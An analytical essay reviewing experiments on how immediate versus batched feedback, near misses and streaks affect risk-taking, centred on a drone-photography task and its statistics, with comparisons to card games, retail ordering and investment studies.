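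The closed-loop drone students also knew the odds, and they had never seen a crash when they made each decision. This experience may have made the stated 2% feel smaller. That effect can't be the main reason for long flights, because open-loop students planned too many rounds before they had any experience. Longer flights at later junctions wouldn't show that experience had this effect, since the best policy is also to fly further there.

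### Lucky escapes

A run can end safely because the system worked well or because of luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argues that organisations find it hard to learn from them. In one experiment, students managed a simulated vehicle day by day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone received data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to risk carrying on.

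They weren't necessarily irrational. If the failure data give only an estimate of the risk, each survival is some evidence that the true risk is lower. Suppose the estimate is 10% because 2 of 20 earlier missions failed. Three more missions that survived the same hazard would lower it to 2 in 23, or 8.7%. If the estimate rests on 20 failures in 200 missions, three survivals lower it only to 9.9%. A Bayesian should therefore become slightly bolder after each survival, but less so when the original estimate rests on more data. If the stated risk is exact, as in the drone task, survival is no reason to become bolder.

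Knowing how close a machine came to failing can reverse the conclusion a supervisor would draw from knowing only that it didn't fail. Suppose a safe type of drone crashes on 1% of flights and narrowly avoids a crash on 4%, while a dangerous type crashes on 5% and narrowly avoids a crash on 20%. An operator who thinks a drone is equally likely to be either type sees it narrowly avoid a crash. If the operator records only "no crash", the estimated probability that the drone is dangerous should fall from 50% to 49%. If the operator records the narrow escape, it should rise to 83%.

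That calculation depends on dangerous drones having more near misses than safe ones, which people often take for granted. Sandman, a writer on risk communication, points out that investigators almost always find near misses after an accident. But nobody catalogues the near misses that weren't followed by one. If a tank that exploded had no more near misses than tanks that didn't, its near misses were poor warnings.

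Other experiments suggest that people's response to a near miss depends on how it looks. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told people about a hurricane threat. Those who also learned of an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard of no near miss, or of one with obvious signs of damage. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, also studied decisions about a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Dillon concludes in *Close encounters* that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster they avoided, and less when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

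Dillon also believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels without changing people's estimates of its likelihood. If so, Bayesian updating can't explain the bolder choices, because it works by changing those estimates. But participants who have just read a probability may repeat it when asked, even if they doubt it, so their answers don't show whether their beliefs changed. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, instead attributes the risky choices to people focusing on details of the case in front of them and neglecting the general failure rate.

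In Liang and colleagues' villages, near misses made people slightly more careful. When disaster struck neighbouring houses but spared a student's own, the share of students who moved house rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 45 to 53 points when it hit their own. This fits Dillon's distinction, because the blackened houses next door were obvious damage. It doesn't fit Bayesian updating, because the students already knew the odds, and damage to a neighbour's house didn't change those odds.

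A supervisor who watches a drone land intact usually sees no damage that would show how close it came to failing. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a similar case, in which an airliner crashed after a landing approach that had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident. The earlier landings showed that the approach could succeed, but counting them as plain successes ignored how little runway remained each time.

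## Whether immediate feedback improves the decision

The students who saw the result of every round earned 28% more on average than those who planned without seeing any. Protte and colleagues concluded that the closed loop, in which people see their results, was more effective, as control theory predicts. But they also concluded that immediate feedback can be counterproductive, because it exposes people to streaks that tempt them to fly too far. Both could be true if feedback helped with some decisions and harmed others, but their experiment provides only weak support for either conclusion.

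### Three changes at once

Closed-loop students saw how their pictures turned out, saw this immediately, and could change their minds before the next round. Open-loop students could do none of these things. If the groups behaved differently, any of these three differences could be the reason.

Separating the effects of these features would require groups that have some of them but not others. For example, one group of students could choose the number of rounds for each junction just before the drone starts there, and see the results when it finishes. They would get feedback but couldn't use it until the next junction. Another group could decide round by round without seeing the pictures.

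A perfect decision-maker would gain nothing from either arrangement. Knowing the value of the current image helps only someone who can still choose whether to fly another round, and results at one junction don't help predict the next, because the odds are known and don't change. Under the best policy, feedback is therefore worth 12 Taler only to someone who can both see the image and act on it. If real students did better or worse in one of the intermediate groups, the cause would have to be psychological. Researchers have separated some of these features in studies of investors and card players, but not in drone tasks.

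### Luck and the difference in pay

| | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average total payoff (Taler) | 652 | 510 |
| Part from selling the drone | 189 | 125 |
| Part from pictures | 462 | 385 |
| Drones that crashed | 30 of 57 (53%) | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Average rounds per junction | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Protte and colleagues called the total payoff "information value" and wrote that the closed-loop group gathered considerably more information about traffic. But the total includes the 400 Taler from selling an intact drone. Based on the crash rates, these sales account for about 45% of the gap between the groups' average payoffs. The closed-loop students' total payoff was 28% higher on average than the open-loop students', but their pictures were worth only 20% more.

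Individual payoffs varied widely, because a student whose drone crashed early earned almost nothing and one whose drone survived usually earned over 1,000 Taler. The published standard deviations are 398 Taler in the closed loop and 380 in the open loop. The standard error of the difference, or how much it would vary by chance with other students, is √(398²/57 + 380²/48), or 76 Taler. The observed difference of 142 Taler is 1.9 times the standard error. If feedback made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% or 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 Taler to a gain of 293. The difference in crash rates is similarly uncertain, since one this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

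The closed-loop students' earnings are also direct evidence of luck. The students averaged 652 Taler, though no strategy can earn more than 603 on average. A gap of 49 Taler isn't unusual with 57 students. But these students often flew too far, so their decisions must have been worth less than 603 on average, and luck must have added more than 49 Taler.

The crash counts support the same conclusion. At 5.9 rounds per junction, about 40 of the 57 closed-loop drones (70%) should have crashed, but only 30 did. At 5.1 rounds per junction, about 31 of the 48 open-loop drones should have crashed, and 33 did. Differences between students lower the expected numbers slightly, but not enough to explain why the group that flew more crashed less. Feedback could only have protected the drones by changing how many rounds students flew, because every round carried the same 2% risk whether or not the student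 saw the picture.

Total pay is too noisy to reveal the benefit of feedback in an experiment of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 12 Taler, researchers would need more than 16,000 students in each group. Judging decisions by their expected value would be much more efficient. For example, flying another round from an image worth 70 at junction 10 loses 3 Taler on average, so researchers could count this as a 3 Taler loss for every student who did it, whether or not the drone crashed. They could also calculate the expected pay of each open-loop plan exactly, because the students fixed every number in advance.

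### Whether feedback made students fly too far

Protte and colleagues based their warning about feedback on the hot hand test, which can't distinguish students who trust streaks from students who ignore them. Their other figures show little harm from feedback, since students flew past the benchmark at 44% of junctions with it and 42% without it.

The clearest sign of harm is that students who exceeded the benchmark exceeded it by 2.88 rounds in the closed loop and 1.88 in the open loop. Some of this difference would appear even if students behaved identically in both, because the battery left more room for excess rounds in the closed loop. The following table shows how large the difference would be if students ignored all results and flew the same number of rounds at every junction. It leaves out crashes and averages only over junctions where the student exceeds the benchmark.

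| Rounds flown at every junction | Excess by the open-loop measure | Average excess by the closed-loop measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.5 |

The closed-loop measure is higher for every plan because a lucky drone reaches 70 in its third or fourth round, and every later round then counts as excess. Going by the published averages, if the closed-loop students had flown the open-loop students' plans without looking at any results, they would have exceeded the benchmark by about 2.4 rounds, at about 45% of junctions. The way the researchers measured the excess therefore explains roughly half of the one-round difference, and feedback seems to have had almost no effect on how often students flew past 70.

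The average number of rounds is a fairer basis for comparison. Closed-loop students flew 0.8 rounds more per junction, but most of that increase was justified, because the best policy is also about 0.5 rounds longer with feedback. Relative to the best policy for their condition, closed-loop students flew about 2.2 rounds too many and open-loop students about 1.9. With about 50 students in each group, that difference of 0.3 rounds could easily be due to chance.

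Protte and colleagues doubted feedback partly because of a 2008 experiment by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, in which people who received more information before predicting sports results became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve as much. That is a reason to be careful about how much data an operator sees before a decision, but it is little evidence about the effect of seeing how the last decision turned out. A 1996 study by Subbotin, which they also cited, is closer to the drone task. In that study, telling people whether their answers to related knowledge questions were right reduced underconfidence but not overconfidence. Feedback with that effect would lead cautious students to fly longer without restraining the bold ones. The drone figures are compatible with this, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

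### Taking more risk before any result arrives

Feedback can change what people choose even if they learn nothing from it. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments on this with 540 participants, 510 online and 30 in a Paris laboratory. In most of the experiments, people chose between a sure number of points and a gamble. The screen always displayed the odds, so they, like the drone students, could learn nothing about their chances from the results.

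For example, one gamble had an even chance of winning 40 points, worth 20 on average, and the alternative was a sure 19 or 21 points. Other gambles had a 10% or 90% chance of winning, or a prize of 60 points. The sure amount was about 5% below the gamble's average value in half of the problems and about 5% above it in the other half. Each online participant faced each problem ten times in a row with feedback and ten times in a row without it, making 240 choices in total. One choice, picked at random at the end, determined their bonus, which averaged £2.68.

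Feedback increased risk-taking in all seven experiments. In the six online experiments, it raised the odds of choosing the gamble by about 80%, which would, for example, take someone from gambling 40% of the time to about 54%. The increase was just as large when the gamble was the worse choice as when it was the better one, so people didn't choose the better option more often. When they also saw the result of the option they had turned down, they chose the better option about 2 percentage points less often.

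This is weaker evidence against feedback than it may seem, because the options differed in value by only 5%, and ten noisy results are too few to reveal so small a difference. The gamble was also, by design, the better option in exactly half of the problems, so a general push towards risk would help as often as it harmed. A drone student's decisions are less balanced. The same push would help a student who might otherwise stop at 25, but every further round is a mistake once the image is worth 70.

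The timing of the effect is the most informative result. If people took more risk because of what they learned from the results, their risk-taking should increase gradually after the first result. In the first experiment, people didn't know whether a series of ten choices would include feedback. They gambled equally often on the first choice whether or not the series included feedback, but more often from the second choice on when it did. They may have learned very quickly from one result, or they may have taken more risk because they now knew more results were coming. In the second experiment, Nasioulas and colleagues told people before each series whether they would see results. When people expected feedback, they took more risk from the first choice, before seeing any results.

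Two more experiments varied the instructions in the same way but showed people the results of both options. Again, people took more risk from the first choice only if they knew feedback was coming. The pattern also mostly held in two experiments where Nasioulas and colleagues replaced the sure amount with a low-risk gamble, although in one of them the effect appeared only on the second choice. When people had no advance notice, their risk-taking rose by the same amount on the second choice whether they had gambled or played safe on the first, and whether they had won or got nothing.

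### Curiosity and regret

Nasioulas and colleagues offered two explanations, depending on what people would see. If people see only the result of the option they choose, curiosity gives them a reason to gamble, because choosing the sure option means never learning how the gamble would have turned out. If they see both results, curiosity shouldn't matter, but they may gamble to avoid the regret they expect to feel if they play safe and see that the gamble would have won.

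If this is right, the effect of seeing both results should be strongest for gambles that usually win, because those most often make the safe choice look bad. Nasioulas and colleagues found this pattern. When people saw only their own result, the effect was about the same at every chance of winning, which is consistent with curiosity as the explanation.

The simplest form of the regret explanation, however, predicts that feedback should make people more cautious when a gamble has only a 10% chance of winning, because the safe option then usually pays more. Feedback had almost no effect on those choices, so the researchers suggested that people feel less regret when the amount they miss is small compared with the prize. That is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and they didn't ask participants how curious they were or how much regret they expected. The evidence that people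 react before seeing outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

They also reanalyzed a 2017 data set with 446 participants. In the problems most like their own, people gambled 42% of the time with feedback and 38% without it, and chose the better option about equally often either way. Participants always chose without feedback before choosing with it, so repetition could explain some of the change.

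### What this means for streaks

The same experiments provide evidence against the idea that success makes people take more risk. The odds of someone choosing a gamble again were 62% lower when it had just paid off than when it had paid nothing. The drop was about as large for gambles with an even chance of winning, which is also the chance that the drone's next picture will improve the image. It was largest for gambles that won 10% of the time and disappeared for those that won 90% of the time. Nasioulas and colleagues interpreted this as the gambler's fallacy, since people seemed to think a second win in a row was unlikely.

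This is the opposite of what the hot hand explanation predicts for the drone students. If they reacted the same way, they would be more likely to stop after a picture that improved the image than after one that didn't. Their flights could still be too long, because they could be curious about the next picture whatever the last one showed. A closed-loop student can find out whether another picture would improve the image only by flying another round, which costs just a few cents on average.

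The comparison is limited because a participant who gambled and lost received nothing for that choice, while a crash ended the drone task. The participants' choices were also separate, whereas each of the drone's gains added to the same image, which could make a series of successes feel more like progress.

A small change to the drone task could separate curiosity from belief in streaks. After a student stopped, the computer could show whether one more picture would have improved the image. Knowing that they will see this should make students stop earlier if curiosity keeps them flying, but should have little effect if they believe in streaks. But it could also make some students fly on to avoid regret, so researchers would need to ask them about their reasons as well.

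### One card at a time, or a number chosen in advance

The Columbia Card Task, a common measure of risk-taking, is more like the drone decision than a choice between two options is. According to UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)*, a player sees 32 cards face down and may turn over as many as they like. Most cards gain the player 10, 20 or 30 points, but one, two or three cards lose them 250, 500 or 750 points and end the round. Before starting, the player knows the size of the gain, the size of the loss and the number of loss cards. In the "hot" version, the player turns over one card at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, they only state how many cards they want to turn over, and usually see no results until they have finished every round.

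The risk in this game rises with every success, unlike the drone's crash risk. Suppose one of the 32 cards takes away 250 points and each of the others adds 30. After k gains, 31 − k gain cards and one loss card remain, so another card is worth turning over as long as 30 × (31 − k) is more than 250. The best plan is therefore to stop after 23 cards. The chance of a loss rises from about 3% on the first card to 10% on the 23rd, so a player who feels that a loss is becoming more likely after a long run of gains is right.

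A perfect player would do equally well in both versions, because they can work out in advance when to stop and will already have allowed for each gain they see along the way. If people turn over more cards in one version than in the other, the difference must come from how they react to the procedure.

In *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*, Markiewicz, Kubińska and Tyszka (2015) gave 256 students in Cracow either the hot version of a card task, which provides immediate feedback, or the cold version. Students turned over an average of 27 cards in the hot version and 13 in the cold one, which suggests that immediate feedback makes people take more risks.

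But the hot game was rigged. In 54 of its 63 rounds, the software placed the loss cards at the end of the deck, so that players could turn over every gain card without a loss. The designers wanted to find out where people would stop if no loss interrupted them. In a fair game with one loss card, a player would get through 27 cards safely 16% of the time, and with three loss cards only about once in 500 attempts. Students who saw this round after round had good reason to suspect that the deck was safer than the instructions said, so some of their apparent recklessness may have been sensible learning from false results.

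### Trend-followers

Markiewicz and colleagues wanted to know whether the hot version measures belief in streaks as well as willingness to take risks. Before the card game, the students watched 20 series of ten fair coin tosses and predicted the next toss after each one. The researchers used only two of the predictions, one after three heads in a row and one after three tails. They classed the 48 students who expected both runs to continue as trend-followers, and the 110 who expected both to end as contrarians. They left the other 98 unclassified.

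Trend-followers turned over more cards than contrarians in the hot version but not in the cold one. In a second study, 65 students in Warsaw played only the hot version, and trend-followers again turned over more cards. This is some of the best evidence that streaks lead people to continue in a task like the drone task, because the researchers measured belief in streaks separately from the risky choices.

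But the effect explains little of the gap between the hot and cold versions. Judging by the published effect size, trend-followers in the first study turned over only about one and a half more cards than contrarians in the hot version, while the two versions differed by nearly 14 cards. Contrarians also turned over far more cards in the hot version than in the cold one, so most of the increase must have had another cause.

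The classification was also crude. A student who guessed at random would have a one-in-four chance of ending up in each group, so 256 guessers would produce about 64 trend-followers, more than the 48 in the study. Many of those 48 may therefore not have believed in streaks. Including them would tend to hide a true difference between the groups, so the effect of believing in streaks could be larger than the one measured. The second study compared only 18 trend-followers with 9 contrarians, too few to estimate how much larger the effect could be.

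### Honest decks reverse the result

In *Jokers in the deck*, Kapadia, Tang and John (2026) placed the loss cards at random, as they had told players in the instructions. They recruited 405 people in the United States, each of whom played 24 rounds of one version. About half received a bonus of $1 for every 100 points. Besides the hot and cold versions, the study included two in between. In the "warm" version, players chose all their cards first and then watched the computer turn them over. In the new "toasty" version, players chose a batch of cards, saw the results and could then choose another batch.

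In an honest game, a loss card can end a hot or toasty round before the player wants to stop. Kapadia and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how many cards people would have turned over without the interruption.

| Version | When players see results | Can they revise within a round? | Estimated cards, no bonus | Estimated cards, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | After all rounds (total score only) | No | 12.7 | 13.2 |
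| Warm | At the end of each round | No | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Toasty | After each batch | Yes | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Hot | After each card | Yes | 10.1 | 9.3 |

With honest decks, people took the most risk when they saw no results. The cold figures are almost the same as in Cracow, but the hot figures are about 10 cards instead of 27. The two studies differed in their players and in some of the rules, so rigging may not explain the whole difference. But honest feedback had the opposite effect, so it is hard to attribute the Cracow result to immediate feedback itself.

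The four versions also separate some of the features that the drone experiment changed together. The warm version adds results to the cold one but doesn't let players revise their choices within the round. This is the cleanest comparison, because players in both versions commit to a number and no loss card can cut their choice short. On average, they chose about 8 cards more than the best number in the cold version and about 4 more in the warm one. The hot version also lets players decide after every card, and the estimates changed by less than one card between warm and hot. A hot version in which players choose card by card but learn only later whether they won or lost would help to isolate the effect of timing. Millisecond, which supplies the software, lists such a version on its *Columbia Card Task* page.

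Age may affect how people respond to these differences. In *Risky choice in younger versus older adults*, Huang, Wood and colleagues (2013) gave 158 people either the warm or the cold version. They found no overall difference in risk-taking between younger and older players, but the effect of age differed between the two versions. The drone students were 24 years old on average, so older operators might react differently to the same feedback.

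### Fewer cards without good scores

Players in Kapadia and colleagues' experiment did badly in every version. The best strategy would earn about 2,600 points over the 24 rounds, but the average score was around minus 2,000. No more than a fifth of any group finished above zero, although anyone could have scored zero by turning over no cards. Bonuses made no clear difference. Seeing results made people more careful, but they still didn't learn to play well.

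Deciding after every card may even have lowered players' scores. Hot players averaged minus 2,693 points, significantly worse than the warm players' minus 1,864. They hit a loss card in 13 of the 24 rounds, compared with 10 for warm players. These figures depend partly on luck, but with about 100 people in each version, a difference of three losses per person is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that hot players pay less attention to how much they could win or lose. *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing* (Markiewicz and Kubińska, 2015) calculated how strongly each feature of a round influenced the number of cards people turned over. Cold players took account of the gain, the loss and the number of loss cards, but hot players reacted mainly to the number of loss cards. That study used rigged decks, but Kapadia and colleagues found a similar pattern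 with unrigged ones. Compared with the average across versions, hot players responded less to the amounts and more to the number of loss cards. A drone operator who concentrated on the risk of the next round might neglect the cost of a crash, which is highest at the first junctions.

The toasty players could decide for themselves how often to see results. In 77% of rounds, they chose all their cards in a single batch, saw the results once and stopped. No player checked the results after every card in more than one round. The players showed little demand for constant feedback, though the slow animation may have discouraged them from asking more often.

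The restraint that card players showed with honest feedback may not carry over to drones. Those players lost about half of their rounds and could take each loss as a warning for the next round. The drone students never saw a crash while they still had decisions to make, so in that respect their feedback was more like the rigged deck's. Supervisors whose machines rarely fail get similar feedback, and we can't tell from the honest card games whether seeing each safe result would make them more or less careful.

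## The argument for intermittent feedback

Protte and colleagues expected operators to do better with intermittent feedback than with a report on every step. But they compared feedback after every round with no feedback at all, and left the best amount and frequency to later research. Their recommendation therefore rests on an argument, which needs four premises:

1. People who see every result react to random variation as if it meant something.
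2. They react to it less when the results arrive in batches.
3. This improvement is worth more than what the operator loses by learning things later.
4. No other way of helping the operator would work as well.

### Retailers who chased yesterday's sales

The best-known evidence that frequent feedback makes people react to noise comes from experiments on ordering stock. In four such experiments, Lurie and Swaminathan (2009, *Is timely information always better?*) found that people performed worse with more frequent feedback when random noise affected the results.

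MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first experiment. Seventy-six students played retailers who stocked a perishable product and couldn't carry unsold items over to the next period. They played two 30-day games, in which some ordered every day and others once or twice a week. After each period, they saw the demand and their profit before ordering again. All the students received sales figures for each day, but those who got them daily earned less than those who got them less often, particularly when demand varied widely. They seemed to give too much weight to the previous day.

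An example shows how batching feedback could help. Suppose a retailer buys sandwiches for $5, sells them for $10 and throws away the leftovers. Each day's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, regardless of demand the day before. The best order is always 50, which earns $125 a day on average. A retailer who orders yesterday's demand each day earns only $83. If the same retailer gets a report every three days and orders the average daily demand in it, the profit rises to $111, or to $118 with a report every six days.

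Following the latest report is equally wrong in all three cases, but the mistake costs the retailer less when the report averages several days, because that average is usually closer to 50 than a single day's figure. Someone who understood the problem and always ordered 50 would earn $125 on any schedule. Batched reports can therefore improve people's results without improving their understanding.

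Lurie and Swaminathan's weekly group also had fewer chances to change their orders. If people change orders whenever they can, having fewer chances could have raised profits even if the group had received daily reports. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let everyone order equally often and vary only how often they receive reports.

Frequent reports also give people more practice, which may correct other mistakes. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes economist Cary Deck's work on the tendency to order stock too close to average demand, even when the profit margin justifies ordering much more or much less. The title of Deck's paper states that experience minimises this error.

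### Contractors and their unhappy customers

*The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2016) describes a field experiment in Spain that changed the feedback reports that contractors received but not their work. The 800 plumbers, painters and other contractors did home repairs for Multiasistencia, a company that handles claims for insurers. After each repair, the company asked customers how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted anyone who answered 6 or less as a detractor. Contractors earned a monthly bonus if they had few enough detractors.

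The researchers randomly assigned each contractor to weekly or monthly reports for three months. Some reports gave only the number of detractors, while others listed the jobs that produced them. About 10% of the customers surveyed were detractors when contractors received monthly totals, compared with 8.4% when they received monthly lists. Contractors who received weekly reports, with or without the list, did no better than those who received monthly totals.

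Reports improved the work only when they were both detailed and monthly. Monthly totals were no better than weekly totals. By the end of a month, a contractor who had kept four weekly lists had the same information as one who received a single monthly list, but apparently made less use of it.

Casas-Arce and colleagues' explanation is that contractors concentrated on the latest report and neglected earlier ones. A week's results can be very misleading. Suppose a contractor does ten surveyed jobs a week, each with a 10% chance of producing a detractor. Even if the quality of their work never changes, 35% of weekly reports will contain no detractors and 26% will contain two or more. A contractor who changes how they work after each report will often be responding to luck.

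Casas-Arce and colleagues had good reason to suspect that contractors with weekly reports overreacted to the latest one. These contractors performed worse after learning in the first week that they had probably missed the monthly target, but that could be because they had less reason to try hard once the bonus was unlikely. They also performed worse in the first week of the next month if the last report had been bad. The lost bonus can't explain that, because everyone then had a fresh chance at one.

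The evidence has limits. Managers preferred frequent reports, so only about 100 contractors received each kind of monthly report, while about 300 received each kind of weekly report. The share of very satisfied customers didn't differ between the groups. Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies favoured frequent feedback, although many of those also changed the detail of the reports or added training.

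The company also paid bonuses for finishing on time and for scheduling jobs through a handheld device. The frequency of reports made no difference to either, presumably because contractors already knew whether they had done them. Similarly, delaying reports to someone supervising a drone will have little effect if they can watch the drone or its pictures directly.

In Strategic Finance, the researchers suggested that their findings could apply wherever people have something to learn and some choice in how they work. They also said that people may find it harder to learn from monthly information if their tasks take longer or occur less often. The contractors could learn what customers liked, but the drone students already knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn about them from the results.

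Hagmann, Harman and Gonzalez (2015), in *Wait, Wait... Don't Tell Me*, also changed when people saw results without changing how often they decided. They had 1,216 people choose 110 times between a sure 4 points and a gamble worth 5 on average. Some people saw each result immediately, while others saw results in batches of ten, with every outcome listed separately. Among people who hadn't been told the odds, batches changed how they explored the options early on and led them to choose much like people who knew the odds.

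One likely reason is that a few unlucky results can put people off a good option before they have tried it enough. Receiving results in batches makes them wait before they judge it. The drone students had less to gain from waiting than an operator with an unfamiliar machine would.

### When the next decision depends on the last result

Waiting for results is more harmful when a person needs them to decide what to do next. Osman, Glass and colleagues (2017), in *Reward and Feedback in the Control over Dynamic Events*, asked people in London to steer a number on a screen towards a target. Participants had three inputs and had to work out which one raised the number, which lowered it and which did nothing. The number also moved a little at random on every trial.

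Some participants saw the number after every trial and others after every fifth. Those who saw it less often chose much worse settings in all three experiments, even though everyone learned after every trial whether the number had moved closer to the target. Participants learned this from points in the first experiment and from the expression on a supervisor's face in the other two.

The frequent-feedback groups had only 10 or 11 people each because Osman and colleagues relied on similar results from their earlier studies. The group sizes printed for the second experiment also don't add up to its 64 participants. But the same large difference appeared in three experiments, which is unlikely to be luck.

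Even a perfect controller would do worse at this task with less frequent feedback. The random movement had a standard deviation of 8, and the safe zone extended 10 points either side of the target. A person who knew exactly how the inputs worked and saw the number every time could correct for all but the latest random movement, keeping the number in the safe zone 79% of the time. If the same person saw the number only every fifth time and ignored the other signals, the random movements would accumulate, and the number would be in the safe zone 57% of the time.

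Yesterday's demand has no bearing on tomorrow's, so the sandwich seller loses nothing by ignoring it, whereas a person steering towards a target needs to know the current position. The drone task combines the two situations. A student can safely ignore the sequence of gains and failures, but needs to know the value of the image to decide whether to stop.

In the drone task, less frequent feedback would cost a perfect decision-maker at most 12 Taler, the full value of feedback after every round. Because this loss would be small, less frequent feedback could still benefit real students if it corrected even a modest error. However, the drone data contain little evidence that feedback caused the long flights.

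### Investors who look less often take more risk

Less frequent feedback might even make flights longer. Economists have found that investors put more money at risk when they deal with their investments less often, and usually explain this by myopic loss aversion. People are loss averse if they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and myopic if they judge each short period separately instead of considering the overall result.

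*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) tested whether the frequency of feedback affects how much risk people take. In each of nine rounds, players received some money and chose how much to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their stake, and otherwise lost it. One group placed a bet and saw the result every round. The other group, which fixed its bets for three rounds at a time and then saw the three results together, bet more.

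Loss aversion can explain the difference. A bet of 100 has a one-third chance of winning 250 and a two-thirds chance of losing the 100, so it gains about 17 on average. Someone who feels losses one and a half times as strongly as gains turns it down, because the possible win is worth 83 (a third of 250) and the possible loss counts as 100 (two thirds of 100, times one and a half). Over three such bets, one win is enough to come out ahead, so the chance of an overall loss falls from 67% to 30%. The possible gains are then worth 139 and the possible losses count as 133, so the same person accepts.

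Other researchers had questioned whether this effect would hold with more realistic investments. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, therefore tested six versions of the game with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. In every version, students who decided and saw results every third round took more risk. In the most realistic version, with smaller gains and losses, 30 rounds and returns that built up over time, they invested 12 percentage points more of their money.

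However, this design changes both how often people see results and how often they can decide. The same three researchers separated these in two large studies and found that the effect came from how often people could decide (*Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, 2026). *Does commitment or feedback influence myopic loss aversion?* (2008) had already found that longer commitment had a substantial effect and less frequent feedback a much smaller one, although each influenced the other. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* likewise concluded that the freedom to change an investment mattered at least as much as the frequency of feedback.

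If the same is true of drones, showing operators their results less often will hardly affect how much risk they take, provided they can still stop after every pass. Making them commit to three passes at a time might affect their risk-taking more, but would also prevent them from stopping after the first. The finding also makes it more plausible that Lurie and Swaminathan's weekly retailers did better because they changed their orders less often.

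Another reason to doubt that myopic loss aversion would lengthen drone flights is that the effect depends on the kind of risk. Schwaiger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which it disappeared when the bet had an even chance of winning. According to *Myopic loss aversion* (2013), Langer and Weber argued that the effect may even reverse when people face a small chance of a large loss and a good chance of a moderate gain, as with risky "junk" bonds.

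A drone round has a similar profile, with a 2% chance of a crash and a 50% chance of a better picture. One reason Langer and Weber gave is that people become less sensitive to each additional gain. An operator may be more pleased to see three small gains separately than to see their total, while a crash is painful either way, so grouping the results could make another flight less attractive.

Loss aversion also can't explain why anyone would accept a bad bet. Flying on from an image worth 70 loses money on average at every junction, so a student who knows the odds and dislikes losses should stop there however the results are grouped. Grouping could at most encourage such students to fly on when they would otherwise stop too early. But the students who flew past 70 were clearly not deciding this way, so the theory is a poor guide to how they would react to grouped results.

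### How long to wait for a report

Whether batches are worth the delay depends on how noisy the results are and how much harm a fault does. Suppose a machine sends its operator the average of every k results. If the results are independent, averaging them divides the random variation by the square root of k, so the operator must wait for four times as many results to halve the variation.

In a batch of k rounds, a fault can run for anywhere from one round to k rounds before the operator sees a report, depending on when it starts. If it is equally likely to start in any round, the average is (k + 1)/2 rounds. The following table applies this to a machine that succeeds half the time.

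| Rounds per report | Standard deviation of the reported success rate | Reports with at least 75% success, by luck | Average rounds that a new fault runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 25 points | 31% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 18 points | 14% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 12.5 points | 4% | 8.5 |

Reports on larger batches are less often misleadingly good. This should help if people become too optimistic after a lucky set of results, as the coin-tossers in Roberts and colleagues' experiments did. But a drone can fly only eight rounds at a junction, so a student who received a single report on all eight would have no decisions left to make there.

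The sandwich shop shows how to choose an interval. The retailer who orders yesterday's demand loses about $42 a day compared with the best order. With a report every k days, the loss is 42/k. Now suppose the shop's fridge also breaks down from time to time, and the retailer finds out only from the next report. Let B be the chance that a breakdown starts on a given day, multiplied by the daily cost of the spoiled food. The total daily loss is then

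42/k + B × (k + 1)/2,

which is lowest when k is close to √(84/B). If a breakdown starts on one day in 20 and costs $60 a day, B is 3 and the retailer should get a report about every five days. If the breakdown costs $2,000 a day, B is 100 and the retailer should get a report every day, even though this means continuing to chase yesterday's demand.

The formula assumes that the first report after a fault is enough to reveal it. This is true of a broken fridge, but not of a machine whose success rate has slipped from 50% to 40%. The operator would need many results to recognise such a change, and so loses less by waiting for them.

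Averaging also does little to reveal whether a small risk is worth taking. If a student flies on from an image worth 70 at the last junction, the student loses 3 Taler on average. But most rounds don't end in a crash and a few cost 400 Taler, so the result has a standard deviation of about 56. The average of five rounds still has a standard deviation of 25. It would take about 350 rounds to reduce it to 3, the size of the loss the student is trying to detect.

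In practice the student would never see that average, because a crash ends the task. Feedback in batches would make a surviving drone's record look steadier, but the record would still leave out the crashes.

### Separate schedules for danger and progress

Delaying some reports does more harm than delaying others, so it makes little sense to send them all on the same schedule. An operator needs to know at once that a motor is overheating, because the next pass may destroy the drone. News that the last pass did not sharpen the picture can often wait, unless the operator needs the picture to decide whether to fly again. A system could send warnings of danger immediately and summarise progress every few passes.

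The drone experiment couldn't test this arrangement because its crashes came without warning. Even an instant report on the drone's condition would not have helped anyone avoid one. In real machines, a rising temperature or a weakening signal may give the operator time to act, and delaying that information would remove one of the main benefits of supervision.

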